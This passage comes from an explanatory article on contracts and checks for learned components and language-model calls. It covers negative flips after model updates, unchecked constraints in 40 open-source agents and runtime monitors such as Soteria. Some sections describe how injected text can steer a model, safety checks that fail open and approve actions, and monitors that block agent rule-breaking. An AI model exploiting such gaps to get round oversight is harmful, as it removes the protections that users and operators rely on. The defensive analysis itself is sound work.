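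The National Academies are more sceptical about current networks. Their report finds that learned components make significant numbers of errors, partly because sensors miss things and partly because learning is statistical. It concludes that the components fall short of safety-critical standards because they can't guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. Developers would have to redesign them to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout the operating domain. The report also accepts that the training data will always be an incomplete specification.

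These findings don't rule out certification, but they suggest using networks where the rest of the system can catch their errors. The Level C limit has roughly this effect. It makes the most sense for a component with a conventional backup or a crew that has time to notice a mistake. It would be less convincing for a function that people come to depend on after years of good results, and EASA warns that operators may trust a system too much.

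The approach also depends on what happens after approval, because the test results no longer apply if the mix of inputs changes. Operators therefore have to watch for falling performance and collect new data for retraining. The National Academies consider this cycle necessary for any system that will meet new kinds of objects. After each round of retraining, an assessor needs to decide how much of the safety case to repeat.

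Researchers are also studying levels stricter than Level C. In July 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration published *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, where DAL A is the strictest level. The paper uses the Overarching Properties, an alternative to a fixed list of development steps. An applicant has to show that the specified behaviour is what people need, that the system behaves as specified, and that any part the specification doesn't call for is harmless. For a network, the last two are the hardest to show.

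## What happens when learned components are combined or replaced?

A safety case for a self-driving car has to cover many networks working together. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) report in *Feature Interactions on Steroids* that Baidu's driving system Apollo combined 18 trained models. Engineers usually manage a system of that size by dividing it into parts and checking each part against its own specification. Kästner and colleagues show how much this approach relies on specifications by comparing a system that calculates taxes with one that writes captions for photographs.

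### Assigning blame in a tax calculator

The tax calculator has three parts. The first works out a person's adjusted income, the second works out deductions, and the third writes the tax return. Suppose, in a much simplified tax system, that adjusted income is salary minus pension contributions and that the deduction is 10% of adjusted income. Someone with a salary of 50,000 and pension contributions of 5,000 has an adjusted income of 45,000 and a deduction of 4,500, and owes tax on 40,500. A faulty program reports 45,000 instead:

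| Part | Input it received | Its output | Right output for that input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted income | Salary 50,000, pension 5,000 | 50,000 | 45,000 |
| Deductions | 50,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Tax return | 50,000 and 5,000 | Tax due on 45,000 | Tax due on 45,000 |

The deduction is wrong for this person but right for the income figure the second part received, so the bug is in the first part. Repairing that part corrects the tax return. If the other parts meet their specifications, a repair cannot turn a correct return into a wrong one.

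That condition matters because two bugs can cancel out. If the second part deducted 19% by mistake, the faulty program would produce the right answer, 50,000 − 9,500 = 40,500. Repairing the first part would change the result to 45,000 − 8,550 = 36,450. Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that a repair can expose a bug like this, but point out that the bug was already there. Comparing the 8,550 deduction with the 10% rule would reveal it.

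### A blender on a cake

The captioning system in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) runs three trained models in sequence. A detector uses the photograph to score words from a vocabulary of 1,000. A language model (an older statistical kind, much simpler than ChatGPT) turns these words into the 500 most likely sentences without using the photograph. A reranker then compares the sentences with the photograph and picks one.

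For a photograph with no blender in it, the system produced the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake". Each model was partly at fault:

| Model | What went wrong | What partly excuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | It listed "blender" | It gave the word a score of only 0.57 |
| Language model | It wrote an implausible sentence | It had received the word "blender", and it ranked the sentence only 108th of 500 |
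| Reranker | It chose a sentence containing a low-scoring word | None of the top sentences was very good |

The method that worked for the tax calculator fails here because nobody can say what each model's correct output would have been. Even the detector's score may have been reasonable, since 43% of the words that a well-calibrated detector scores at 0.57 should be absent from the picture.

Another photograph showed a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard. The detector wrongly included "computer" with a score of 0.91 and gave "glasses" only 0.63. The caption was "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". Nushi and colleagues then corrected the detector's output by removing "computer" and setting the scores of words for things in the picture to 1. The new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear, although there was no person in the photograph. The language model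 had assigned a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses, so it generated a caption in which a person wore them.

To find out how often corrections help, Nushi and colleagues paid online workers to correct each model's output for 1,000 photographs. They fed the corrected outputs back into the system and asked workers to rate the final captions:

| What the workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
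|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector: objects | 69.1% |
| Detector: activities | 57.1% |
| Detector: objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three models | 86.9% |

Most corrections helped, and correcting everything helped most. But correcting the activities didn't help, either alone or on top of the object corrections. The small drops may be due to chance, though Nushi and colleagues also attribute them to the language model, which often couldn't form a sensible sentence with the corrected verb and wrote captions such as "A woman holding an office". The system's designers had expected the detector to be the best place to start, but correcting the reranker helped more. They could not have worked this out from the three models' separate accuracy scores.

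The corrections came from people, so they show what nearly perfect components would achieve. A retrained detector would correct some words and get others wrong. Developers can also avoid dividing the task by training a single network to go straight from photograph to caption, as some teams did. That removes the mismatch between models, but also the intermediate word lists and sentences that people could inspect.

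### How later models adapt to earlier errors

In the teddy-bear example, the detector's mistakes had hidden a weakness in the language model. Correcting an input can also do harm if a later model has adapted to the error. Suppose one model predicts delivery times that are always five minutes too short. A second model, trained on these predictions and the actual arrival times, learns to add five minutes, so customers see accurate times. If the team responsible for the first model then corrects it, customers see times that are five minutes too long.

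Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), drawing on their experience at Google, describe in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* how teams sometimes stack correction models, each trained to correct the output of the one below it. The stack can reach what they call an "improvement deadlock", in which making any one model more accurate makes the whole system worse.

Ordinary programs can also depend on errors in other software, as some applications relied on unintended behaviour in early Windows. But a programmer can delete a hand-written correction such as "time + 5", while removing the correction that the second delivery model learned requires retraining that model.

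Models can depend on one another's errors even if none of them receives another's output. Suppose three classifiers vote on ten pictures, and the majority decides:

| Classifier | Pictures it gets wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A, old version | 1, 2 and 3 | 70% |
| B | 4 and 5 | 80% |
| C | 6 and 7 | 80% |
| Majority with the old A | none | 100% |
| A, new version | 4 and 6 | 80% |
| Majority with the new A | 4 and 6 | 80% |

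The new version of A is better by itself, but it makes its mistakes on pictures that B or C also gets wrong. Sculley and colleagues warn that improving one member of such a group can have this effect. They call the general problem "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The phrase also applies within a single model. If the values of one input change, retraining may change the weight the model gives to all the others.

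A team may not know which programs depend on its model. Programming tools can list the code that calls a routine, but tools that track which programs read a model's stored predictions are much less common. Sculley and colleagues suggest restricting access to predictions and giving users a frozen copy of a model until they have tested the new version. But the frozen copy gradually goes out of date, and someone has to maintain several versions at once.

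### Why a higher average doesn't make a replacement safe

Under Liskov and Wing's rule, a replacement is safe if it keeps every promise its predecessor made. Checking this requires a statement of the promises. For most models, a team has only an average accuracy on test cases, which doesn't show whether the new model still handles the cases the old one got right. Suppose an old model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and a new one answers 850:

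| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 760 | 40 |
| Old model wrong | 90 | 110 |

The new model gains 90 answers and loses 40. Researchers call each lost answer a negative flip. The same two averages would be possible with no negative flips at all, or with as many as 150. The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's correct answers that are lost:

NFR = P(new model wrong | old model right) = 40/800 = 5%

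The substitution rule requires this rate to be zero across all permitted inputs, including unlabelled ones, but a test on labelled cases can only estimate the rate.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, August 2026) examined six updates to openly available language models. The new versions were better by 4 to 29 percentage points on average, but each got some answers wrong that the old version had got right. In five of the updates, the older model had solved 43 to 125 of 164 programming tasks, and the newer one failed 10 to 17 of those solved tasks.

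One of the lost answers was to a school arithmetic problem. A teacher gives five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who pay $15. The older model gave the correct total of $7,425 for the 33 classes. The newer one gave $2,925, which is the total for 13 classes, as if there were only one weekday. Sheng and Lu set both models to always choose the most probable next token, so random sampling did not cause the difference.

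They also looked for warning signs that an update was likely to break an answer. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions, while measures of how far the two models' probabilities differed helped more often with programs and harder mathematics. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This repaired some negative flips but lost some of the new model's improvements, and only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain. The models had 7 to 9 billion weights and dated from 2023 to 2025, so the rates may differ for the largest current models.

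Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested more recent models. They asked each model to grade, on a scale from 0 to 3, how well a passage of text answered a search query, and compared its grades with those of human judges. They kept the instructions the same while changing the model. One set of instructions asked for a grade directly. The other had the model check the passage against a list of questions first. The table shows how often models gave exactly the human grade on one of the two datasets:

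| Update | Instructions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite 3.1 to 3.5 | Direct grade | 46.8% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | Direct grade | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | List of questions | 39.0% | 45.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen3 8B | List of questions | 47.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3 8B to Qwen3.5 9B | List of questions | 15.2% | 56.4% |

The change from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini made one program much worse and the other somewhat better, so a team can't rely on a model's general reputation when deciding whether to update. Even the Gemini update, which improved the average, got 5.7% of the judgements that the older version had got right wrong. Human judges can disagree by one grade about the same passage, so some of these changes may be harmless. But a fall of 20 points is too large to dismiss as ordinary disagreement, and Yu and colleagues found that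 newer models sometimes applied the grading criteria too strictly.

Developers can also try to limit negative flips during training. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), Xie and colleagues aimed to train the new model as well as possible while keeping the negative flip rate at zero or below a fixed limit. This constraint applies the substitution rule only to a sample. In practice, they replaced the strict limit with an extra training term that draws the new model towards the old one's answers. However, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that protecting a classifier's old categories may make it learn the new ones less well.

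### Requirements that a prompt leaves out

Programs that use a language model usually send it a prompt, a text that contains instructions. The prompt is the nearest thing the program has to a specification, but developers leave many requirements out of it. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to these missing requirements when the model changes.

Yang and colleagues collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. One travel requirement was to mention any visa rules. Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements for its task, and each requirement appeared in half of the prompts for that task. This let them compare how well models met the same requirement with and without being told about it. Small programs or another language model checked the outputs, and a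 person who reviewed 1,095 of these checks agreed with 95.6% of them.

In 41.1% of cases, the models met a requirement at least 98% of the time even though the prompt didn't state it. A developer who tries such a prompt will see good results and may never notice that the requirement is missing.

The results for updates came from three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, all released in 2024. Performance fell in 22.9% of cases, where a case is one requirement in one prompt across one update. Falls of more than 20% affected 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. The update from the May to the August version of GPT-4o made the model 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it. For two other tasks, health advice and lesson planning, falls of more than 20% affected 4.3% of unstated requirements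 and 2.3% of stated ones.

The near doubling may not hold for current models, because it was measured on models that were about two years old by October 2026. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that updates still break working cases in much newer models, but their study didn't compare stated with unstated requirements.

A developer who relies on an unstated requirement is like a caller who assumes that Norvell's bag always returns its oldest element. Stating the requirement in the prompt helps, but the next model may still not meet it, since there were large drops in compliance with stated requirements too. Stating every requirement can also lower compliance. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but with 19 requirements the rate fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3.

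Finding missing requirements by reading outputs is slow. If a requirement matters for 20% of inputs and the model breaks it in half of those, one output in ten shows the problem. Even a developer who spots every violation needs to read 29 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing one, and must repeat this after each update. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a full list of requirements, including those left out of the prompt, and testing all of them automatically whenever the model or the prompt changes.

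### The same trouble in ordinary software

Kästner and colleagues argue that these problems "are not fundamentally new". Their example is two plugins for WordPress, a program for running blogs. One replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a weather report, and the other replaces ":]" with a smiley. Each works properly alone. If the smiley plugin runs first, it turns the last two characters of the weather tag into a smiley, so the weather plugin no longer recognises the tag. Engineers call this a feature interaction.

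More careful specifications wouldn't easily have prevented it. If each plugin required the author's original text as its input, nobody could use the two together. If each had to accept text that other plugins had changed in any way, its specification could guarantee almost nothing about the finished blog post. Interactions through the physical world are even harder to foresee. In an automated house, one device may open a window while a ceiling fan blows the heater's warm air out through it, even though all three devices work as designed.

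Engineers have developed ways of managing feature interactions, and several also suit learned components. They test the whole system as well as its parts. They isolate components, as Android does by preventing apps from accessing one another's files. They also choose a safe default in advance. For example, if cruise control, emergency braking and the map give different speeds for a self-driving car, the car can use the lowest. Nobody needs to know which component is wrong for this rule to work, but a needlessly low value will slow the car down.

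The two kinds of system differ more once someone has found the problem. A blog's owner can set the weather plugin to run first, which prevents this clash in every future post. A similar rule for the captioning system might let captions mention only objects on the detector's list. That would have kept the imaginary person out of the teddy-bear caption, but it would also leave out real people whom the detector had missed. The developers would have to count both kinds of error to decide whether the rule was worth having.

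Hand-written programs sometimes also have to be judged by counting their successes and errors. A hand-written spam filter has no exact definition of spam to meet, so its developers judge it by how much spam it catches and how many real messages it loses. A new version may do better on both measures and still discard an invoice that the old one would have delivered. Conversely, division of whole numbers is exactly defined, so a short program can check every answer from a network trained to do it, even after the network is updated.

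Ordinary software as a whole therefore differs from learned components in degree, as Kästner and colleagues hold. There is a difference in kind between components that have to be right in every case and those that only have to do well on average. Replacing a component of the first kind is either safe or unsafe, and a proof can sometimes establish which. When a team replaces a component of the second kind, it can only estimate how many cases that worked before will fail. Ordinary software contains both kinds, but most learned components are of the second kind because people tend to use training for tasks they can't define.

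## How do programs put contracts around calls to language models?

Most learned components only do well on average, but a program that calls a language model has to act on one particular reply. Suppose an online shop's program asks a model how many dollars to refund for a broken $90 kettle, and the model replies "900". The model's average accuracy doesn't help with this reply. The shop will pay $900 unless some ordinary code stops it:

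```python
reply = ask_model(order, complaint)
if reply.isdecimal() and int(reply) <= order.price:
    refund(order, int(reply))
else:
    pass_to_staff(order)
```

The code around the call by itself guarantees that this program never refunds more than the price, whatever the model replies. Anyone can confirm this by reading the two branches, as in Hoare's rule for conditionals.

In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a call to a language model as a Hoare triple {P} C {Q}, where P is the precondition, C is filling in a request and sending it to the model, and Q is the postcondition. A caller can rely on an ordinary routine's postcondition if someone has shown that the code always establishes it. Nobody can show this for a language model, because its replies vary and text in the request, including text written by a stranger, can steer them. Weng and colleagues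 conclude that Q holds for an LLM call only where the program checks it.

The contract can therefore set conditions in three places. Before the call, the program can check that the order exists. In the request, it can specify the kind of answer it needs. After the call, it can decide which replies to accept.

### Stating a task and checking the result

To check a reply, a programmer has to know what an acceptable reply looks like. Stoica and colleagues distinguish a statement specification, which describes what a task should achieve, from a solution specification, which describes how to verify a result. One specification can do both. "Solve x³ − x = 0" states the task and also gives the test, which is to substitute a proposed answer into the equation. The answer 1 passes because 1 − 1 = 0, and 2 fails because 8 − 2 = 6.

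The substitution test can accept an incomplete answer. A reply that gives only x = 0 passes, although −1 and 1 are also solutions. A cubic equation has at most three solutions, so a program that requires three different numbers and substitutes each of them will accept only a complete answer.

At the other extreme, Stoica and colleagues give the question "Will AGI happen by 2027?" People don't agree on what artificial general intelligence is, and there is no clear way to evaluate an answer. Many practical tasks lie in between, with a check that covers part of what matters:

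| What happened | Possible check | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A Chevrolet dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a recent car for $1 | Reject any offer below a minimum price | A wrong description of the car |
| A lawyer filed a brief, written with ChatGPT, that cited invented cases | Look up every citation in a legal database | A real case that doesn't support the argument |
| Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer the wrong refund policy, and the airline had to honour it | Compare each answer with the written policy | Whatever the comparison gets wrong, since comparing two pieces of prose is hard to program |

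Checking the result can't fix an unclear request. In another example from Stoica and colleagues, a user asks how long it takes to get from Venice to Paris and receives the flight time between the European cities, but she wanted the driving time from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas. The answer may be accurate for the model's interpretation of the question. The program has to ask her which cities she means, or state its assumptions so that she can correct them.

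### What a schema guarantees

Programs often need a reply in a fixed format so that ordinary code can read it. Many model providers offer structured outputs, which force the reply to fit a schema. A schema might require an action field that is either "refund" or "replace" and an amount field that is a whole number.

Providers can enforce a schema through constrained decoding. Before each token, the decoding program works out which tokens could still lead to a reply that fits the schema. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. The model's own scores don't change. Every finished reply therefore fits the schema, provided the decoder has no bugs, but a reply that reaches the length limit may be cut off partway.

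The replies below concern the broken $90 kettle. The customer has asked for a replacement, and the shop's policy entitles her to one:

| Reply | Fits the schema? | Amount at most $90? | What the customer is owed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Of course, I'll sort that out!" | no | no amount given | no |
| action: refund, amount: 900 | yes | no | no |
| action: refund, amount: 90 | yes | yes | no |
| action: replace, amount: 0 | yes | yes | yes |

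Constrained decoding excludes only the first reply, and a simple comparison excludes the second. The program could exclude the third only if it had information about what the customer asked for and what the policy allows. Stoica and colleagues note more generally that structured outputs typically describe the syntax of a reply rather than its meaning.

A schema can also hide a model's uncertainty. Suppose a model has to judge a photograph of the damage, and the schema permits only "approve" and "reject". Without the schema, the model would begin its answer with "I" (as in "I can't tell from this photo") with probability 0.97, "approve" with probability 0.02 and "reject" with probability 0.01. Constrained decoding removes the first option and scales up the other two so that they sum to 1, so the program receives "approve" two times out of three. Adding "unclear" to the permitted values lets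 the model report uncertainty, though it may not do so.

### Call sites in 40 agents

An agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and acts on the replies, for example by editing files or clicking buttons on a website. Weng and colleagues examined 40 popular open-source agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, totalling 13.4 million lines of code. They checked 1,226 places in the code that might call a language model and confirmed 496. They counted 917 outputs from these calls, because one reply can contain several, such as a report and a choice of tool.

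They then traced where each of the 917 outputs went and found that 437 (48%) could decide which code ran next or could themselves run as code. Of these 437, 73% took effect without a user seeing them first, and 175 were free text rather than a choice from a list.

Weng and colleagues sort the constraints on a call into three levels, according to how strongly the program enforces them. For an agent that must not delete files, they might look like this:

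| Level | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Requested in the prompt | The request includes "Do not delete files" | The model makes a mistake, or text in a file tells it to do otherwise |
| Checked in code | The program refuses any command that deletes a file | The check has a bug |
| Impossible by design | The agent has no means of deleting files | It can't fail |

The last level depends on a complete list of what the agent can do. For example, an agent without a delete tool can still delete files if it has a tool that runs any command.

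The 40 programs contained 5,017 constraints. Code checked 70.5% of them, and another 7.6% were impossible to break by design. But for 67% of the constraints that belonged to the request itself, the programs only instructed the model to comply. Yang and colleagues had found in tests of prompts that models don't reliably meet even stated requirements. Code cannot check some requests, such as "reason carefully", but 268 of the unchecked constraints concerned only the form of the reply, which code can always test. For example, TradingAgents specifies at most eight market indicators with exact names, but checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

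The code that handles model replies mostly keeps the program running. Weng and colleagues counted 557 constraints that extracted or cleaned up the usable part of a reply and 479 that handled errors, often by retrying. Only 114 checked that a value was on an approved list or within a range, and 59 requested structured output.

### Deriving a contract without seeing the code

Reading a program shows which checks it has but not which it lacks, so Weng and colleagues needed a separate statement of what each call site should check. They divided the work among four AI agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and gave each one different information.

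The first agent read the code and described what the call was for, leaving out how the program checked replies. Its description had to remain true even if someone replaced the prompt, the reply format and all the checks. The second agent saw only this description and derived the expected contract. It could include a constraint only if omitting that constraint would allow a specific failure, the constraint rejected no legitimate reply, and the other constraints didn't already imply it. The third agent saw only the code and listed the constraints the program enforced. The fourth compared the two lists.

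Three of the human researchers reviewed the results, making 17,428 judgements in all. The reviewers of the expected contracts couldn't see the code either.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Call sites with code checks both before and after the call | 82% |
| Expected constraints that the program didn't fully meet | 63% |
| … among constraints on the reply | 72% |
| … among constraints before the call | 62% |
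| … among constraints on the request | 47% |
| Call sites that met their whole contract | 5.3% (26 of 492) |

Programs partly checked most of the unmet constraints, but not for every value or every path through the code. These partial checks made up 39% of all expected constraints, and another 15% were missing altogether. In 5%, the program allowed exactly what the constraint should have prevented, and in 4% it enforced the constraint too late or too weakly. Call sites whose outputs could steer the program did only slightly better, failing to meet 61% of constraints, compared with 66% elsewhere.

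The 5.3% is low partly because a program has to meet every constraint in a contract, and the median contract had four. If a program met each constraint 37% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all four only 1.9% of the time. Even at 80% each, it would meet all four only 41% of the time. The 63% is therefore a better guide to how much is missing, while the 5.3% better indicates how often a caller can rely on a call site completely.

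### Ten recurring gaps

Weng and colleagues sorted 1,685 of the 1,697 gaps into ten patterns:

| Pattern | Gaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs not checked before the call | 330 | Continue sends a prompt without checking it |
| More authority than the task needs | 90 | OpenManus lets its planner delete plans |
| Task not fully stated in the request | 242 | CodeWhale doesn't tell the model that a user's request is data |
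| Request put together wrongly | 93 | PentAGI inserts a tool's raw output into the request |
| Format only partly checked | 249 | STORM writes an empty section into an article |
| Content not checked | 253 | AgenticSeek keeps a summary even if it is empty |
| Invalid reply treated as a normal result | 146 | JARVIS takes any reply without "yes" to mean that it needs no tool |
| Proposed action not checked | 138 | Goose accepts names of tools it didn't offer |
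| Check left to the prompt | 43 | Gemini CLI trusts the model's statement that nothing changed |
| Check on some paths only | 101 | SWE-agent enforces one action per reply for only one reply format |

Treating an invalid reply as normal is especially harmful in a safety check. Gemini CLI has an optional feature that asks a model whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. The model should answer "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". If the reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails, the code allows the action. The check can end in six ways, and five of them allow the action. Two later safeguards would block the action if they received an error, but they never receive one because the feature has already turned it into an approval.

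### A gate that approves anything but "No"

STORM, a program that writes encyclopedia-style articles, has a similar weakness that fits into a few lines of code. Before it starts, it asks a model whether the user's topic is suitable. The prompt asks for "Yes." or for "No." followed by one of four numbered reasons. The code then tests only whether the reply starts with "No", with a capital N, and approves the topic if it doesn't:

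| Possible reply | What it means | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes. | suitable | approves |
| No. The input violates reason 2 | unsuitable | rejects |
| no, it violates reason 2 | unsuitable | approves |
| The answer is "No." | unsuitable | approves |
| I can't help with this topic. | the model declines | approves |
| Nothing is wrong with this topic. | suitable | treats it as a rejection |

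The program rejects the topic if the request causes an error, but it mishandles replies that aren't in the expected form. The prompt allows two kinds of reply, and the code checks for one and treats any other reply as the second.

The repair is to test for approval instead:

```python
if reply == "Yes.":
    return "Approved"
return "Rejected"
```

This version may reject a suitable topic because the model left out the full stop, so a developer might have it ask again before giving up. But it approves a topic only if the reply is exactly "Yes.", and reading the code is enough to confirm this postcondition. Whether an approved topic is suitable still depends on the model, since "suitable" is no better defined than "pedestrian".

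### How much do the gaps matter?

Weng and colleagues judged 290 of the 1,697 gaps to be technically exploitable, and in 114 of these the missing constraint was part of the problem. These 114 gaps came from 60 underlying faults, 38 of which occurred in run-time tests. Small code changes stopped the original failure in all 38 cases, 23 of them completely. Of the other 22 faults, 15 failed to appear only because the model or its hosting service declined to produce the harmful value. That protection may disappear when a developer switches to another model.

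The study's main weakness is that the expected contract is a judgement. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts might have chosen slightly different constraints. The agent that derived the contracts never saw the code, but the agent that wrote its instructions did and could have passed on the programmers' assumptions. The reviewers flagged 48 descriptions for this reason. Leaving them out changed the share of unmet constraints by less than one percentage point, so this particular problem seems small.

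The possibility that the contracts ask for too much is harder to rule out. The reviewers rarely disagreed about them, with an agreement score of 0.95 (or 0.60 on a more common measure that can be low when nearly all labels are the same). But a model had proposed the constraints they reviewed, and people writing contracts from scratch might agree less. The reviewers also co-wrote the study. The 63% therefore measures distance from a carefully reasoned standard. The smaller counts from the run-time tests are less open to dispute because those failures actually happened.

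### Rules about sequences of actions

A contract for a single call can't express every rule an agent has to follow. For example, an airline may allow its agent to cancel a booking only after checking that the passenger hasn't already flown part of the trip. Each call may meet its own contract, but the agent still breaks the rule if it cancels before checking.

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, write such rules as formulas about the record of an agent's calls. The cancellation rule reads:

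for every call c that cancels a reservation, there is an earlier call c′ that checked the same reservation and returned "no flights flown".

Their system, Soteria, includes a monitor that tests every proposed call against the formulas before it runs. In this example, the agent has checked the wrong booking:

| Proposed call | Result | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Check that no flight of booking 456 has flown | true | allows it |
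| Cancel booking 123 | none | blocks it |
| Check that no flight of booking 123 has flown | true | allows it |
| Cancel booking 123 | cancelled | allows it |

Another rule requires a refund amount to come from data the agent retrieved about that reservation, so the agent can't invent a figure.

A monitor that blocks calls can't enforce a rule about what has to happen later. If an agent must read a file back after writing it but never does, there is no bad call to block. Soteria therefore asks the model for a plan before the agent acts, in the form of a diagram of steps with conditions that decide which step comes next. Dafny, an automatic verifier for ordinary programs, then tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the formulas, that each call meets its tool's precondition, and that the plan can't get stuck. In one example, a plan looked up a reservation, confirmed that the booking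 was less than 24 hours old and cancelled it. The verifier would reject this plan because it doesn't check for flights that have already been flown.

The planner gets eight retries to repair a rejected plan. If all eight fail, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan and relies on the monitor for the rest. Soteria needs the monitor even with a fully verified plan, because the model that carries out the plan may depart from it.

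He and colleagues tried Soteria with four models on 207 tasks. The table gives the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed without breaking a rule:

| Tasks | Best result without Soteria | With Soteria |
|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail orders | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files, documents and terminal commands | 11.6% | 18.6% |

No run with Soteria broke a rule, while the best of the other methods followed the rules in 93% of tasks. The same formulas defined both what the monitor blocked and what counted as a violation, which makes the perfect score less impressive. An agent that never cancelled or refunded anything would also obey both airline rules. With verified plans but no monitor, one model followed the rules in 80% of airline tasks and another in 58%.

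It is harder to establish that the formulas match the airline's policy. A model drafted them, and people checked them by hand against the policy documents, which took a few hours for each set of tasks. The researchers corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results. The proofs also assume that each tool does what its contract states. If the tool that checks for flown flights returns the wrong answer, Soteria can approve a cancellation that breaks the airline's policy.

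### Contracts that include judgement

Many requirements for agents are difficult to turn into formulas. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes a broader contract that covers an agent's whole run: its actions, what it observed and its final answer. The contract has five parts:

- the context, including who is asking and what evidence the agent needs
- the kinds of request it covers
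- the acceptable outcomes
- a procedure for judging a run
- limits on time, cost and permitted actions

The acceptable outcomes can include several results, as in the postcondition for square roots, and one of them may be declining to answer. Song insists that an agent must not treat missing evidence as a negative finding. If a database of available rooms doesn't respond, the agent must not conclude that there are no rooms. It has to report that the information is unavailable or pass the request to a person. STORM's gate makes the opposite mistake by treating a missing answer as a positive one.

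The judging procedure combines code checks with questions that another model answers. Code can confirm that a cited document exists, while a model judges whether the agent's explanation reflects the document faithfully. A run passes only if it passes both kinds of check. If the judge can't reach a conclusion about a safety rule, the run counts as a failure.

Since the same request can produce different runs, Song requires a new version to succeed in all of k repeated trials of a test case, a measure known as pass^k. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time, independently in each trial, has a 77% chance of passing five trials in a row. But passing a few trials is weak evidence of reliability, since ten successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence.

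Song offers no proofs, benchmark or controlled experiment. The method is a plausible way to organise the work, but nothing yet shows how much it improves an agent.

### Ten steps at 99% each

A contract can also state how often an agent has to comply. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) separates hard rules, which an agent may never break, from soft rules, which it may break briefly. A contract might require that the agent breaks no hard rule in at least 95% of sessions. It might also require that, in at least 95% of sessions, the agent recovers within two steps whenever it meets less than 90% of the soft rules.

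Developers then need to know what such promises imply for a chain of steps that must all succeed. If ten steps each succeed with probability 0.99 and their failures are independent, the chain succeeds with probability

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904, or 90.4%.

Without the assumption of independence, a simpler argument gives a lower limit. Each step fails in 1% of runs. At worst, no two steps ever fail in the same run, so failures spoil 10 × 1% = 10% of the runs. The chain therefore succeeds at least 90% of the time. In general, for steps with probabilities p₁ to pₘ,

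P(all succeed) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₘ)].

When the sum in brackets exceeds 1, the limit is simply 0. No better limit is possible without knowing more about how the failures are related:

| How the failures are related | Ten steps at 99% | Four steps at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| As few as possible in the same run | 90% | 0% |
| Independent | 90.4% | 31.6% |
| Always in the same runs | 99% | 75% |

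If each step in a ten-step chain succeeds 99% of the time, assuming that the steps fail independently raises the calculated success rate by only 0.4 percentage points. The assumption matters much more when steps are less reliable or more numerous. A chain of a hundred steps at 99% would succeed 36.6% of the time if failures were independent, but without that assumption the guaranteed minimum is 0. To guarantee 99% for a chain of ten equally reliable steps without assuming independence, each step must succeed 99.9% of the time. Supporting that figure at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 tests of each step without a failure.

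Bhardwaj and colleagues also measured how failures are related in practice. In 6,000 retail and finance tasks, one agent passed its work to another, and both ran on the same model, Mistral Small. Ordinary code scored both agents, so no model's judgement affected the results. The first failed 39.4% of the time and the second 37.2%:

| Outcome | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 38.1% | 59.7% |
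| Both fail | 14.6% | 36.3% |

When either agent failed, both failed in 90% of cases. Multiplying the two success rates therefore underestimates how often a chain that needs both agents will succeed. A design in which one agent serves as a backup for the other fails only when both do, and that happened more than twice as often as independence would predict.

Part of the overlap may have come from the second agent receiving the first one's mistakes. But in a secondary experiment, agents on the same model worked separately and still shared 83–85% of their failures. In the original experiment, giving the second agent a different model reduced the overlap from 90% to 74–79%. The replacement models also differed in how often they failed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using a different model from that of using a better or worse one. All of these models were small, and stronger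 models may share more or fewer of their failures.

### When another model is the judge

Some systems use a second model to judge whether an agent's action is acceptable. This approach needs no formulas and can cover requirements such as tone or fairness. In tests by He and colleagues, one such system, NeMo Guardrails, kept agents within the rules in 60% to 91% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of task. The judge ran on the same model as the agent, which may make both more likely to make the same mistakes.

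A system with contracts usually relies on several kinds of evidence at once:

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| A finished reply fits its schema | The design of the decoder |
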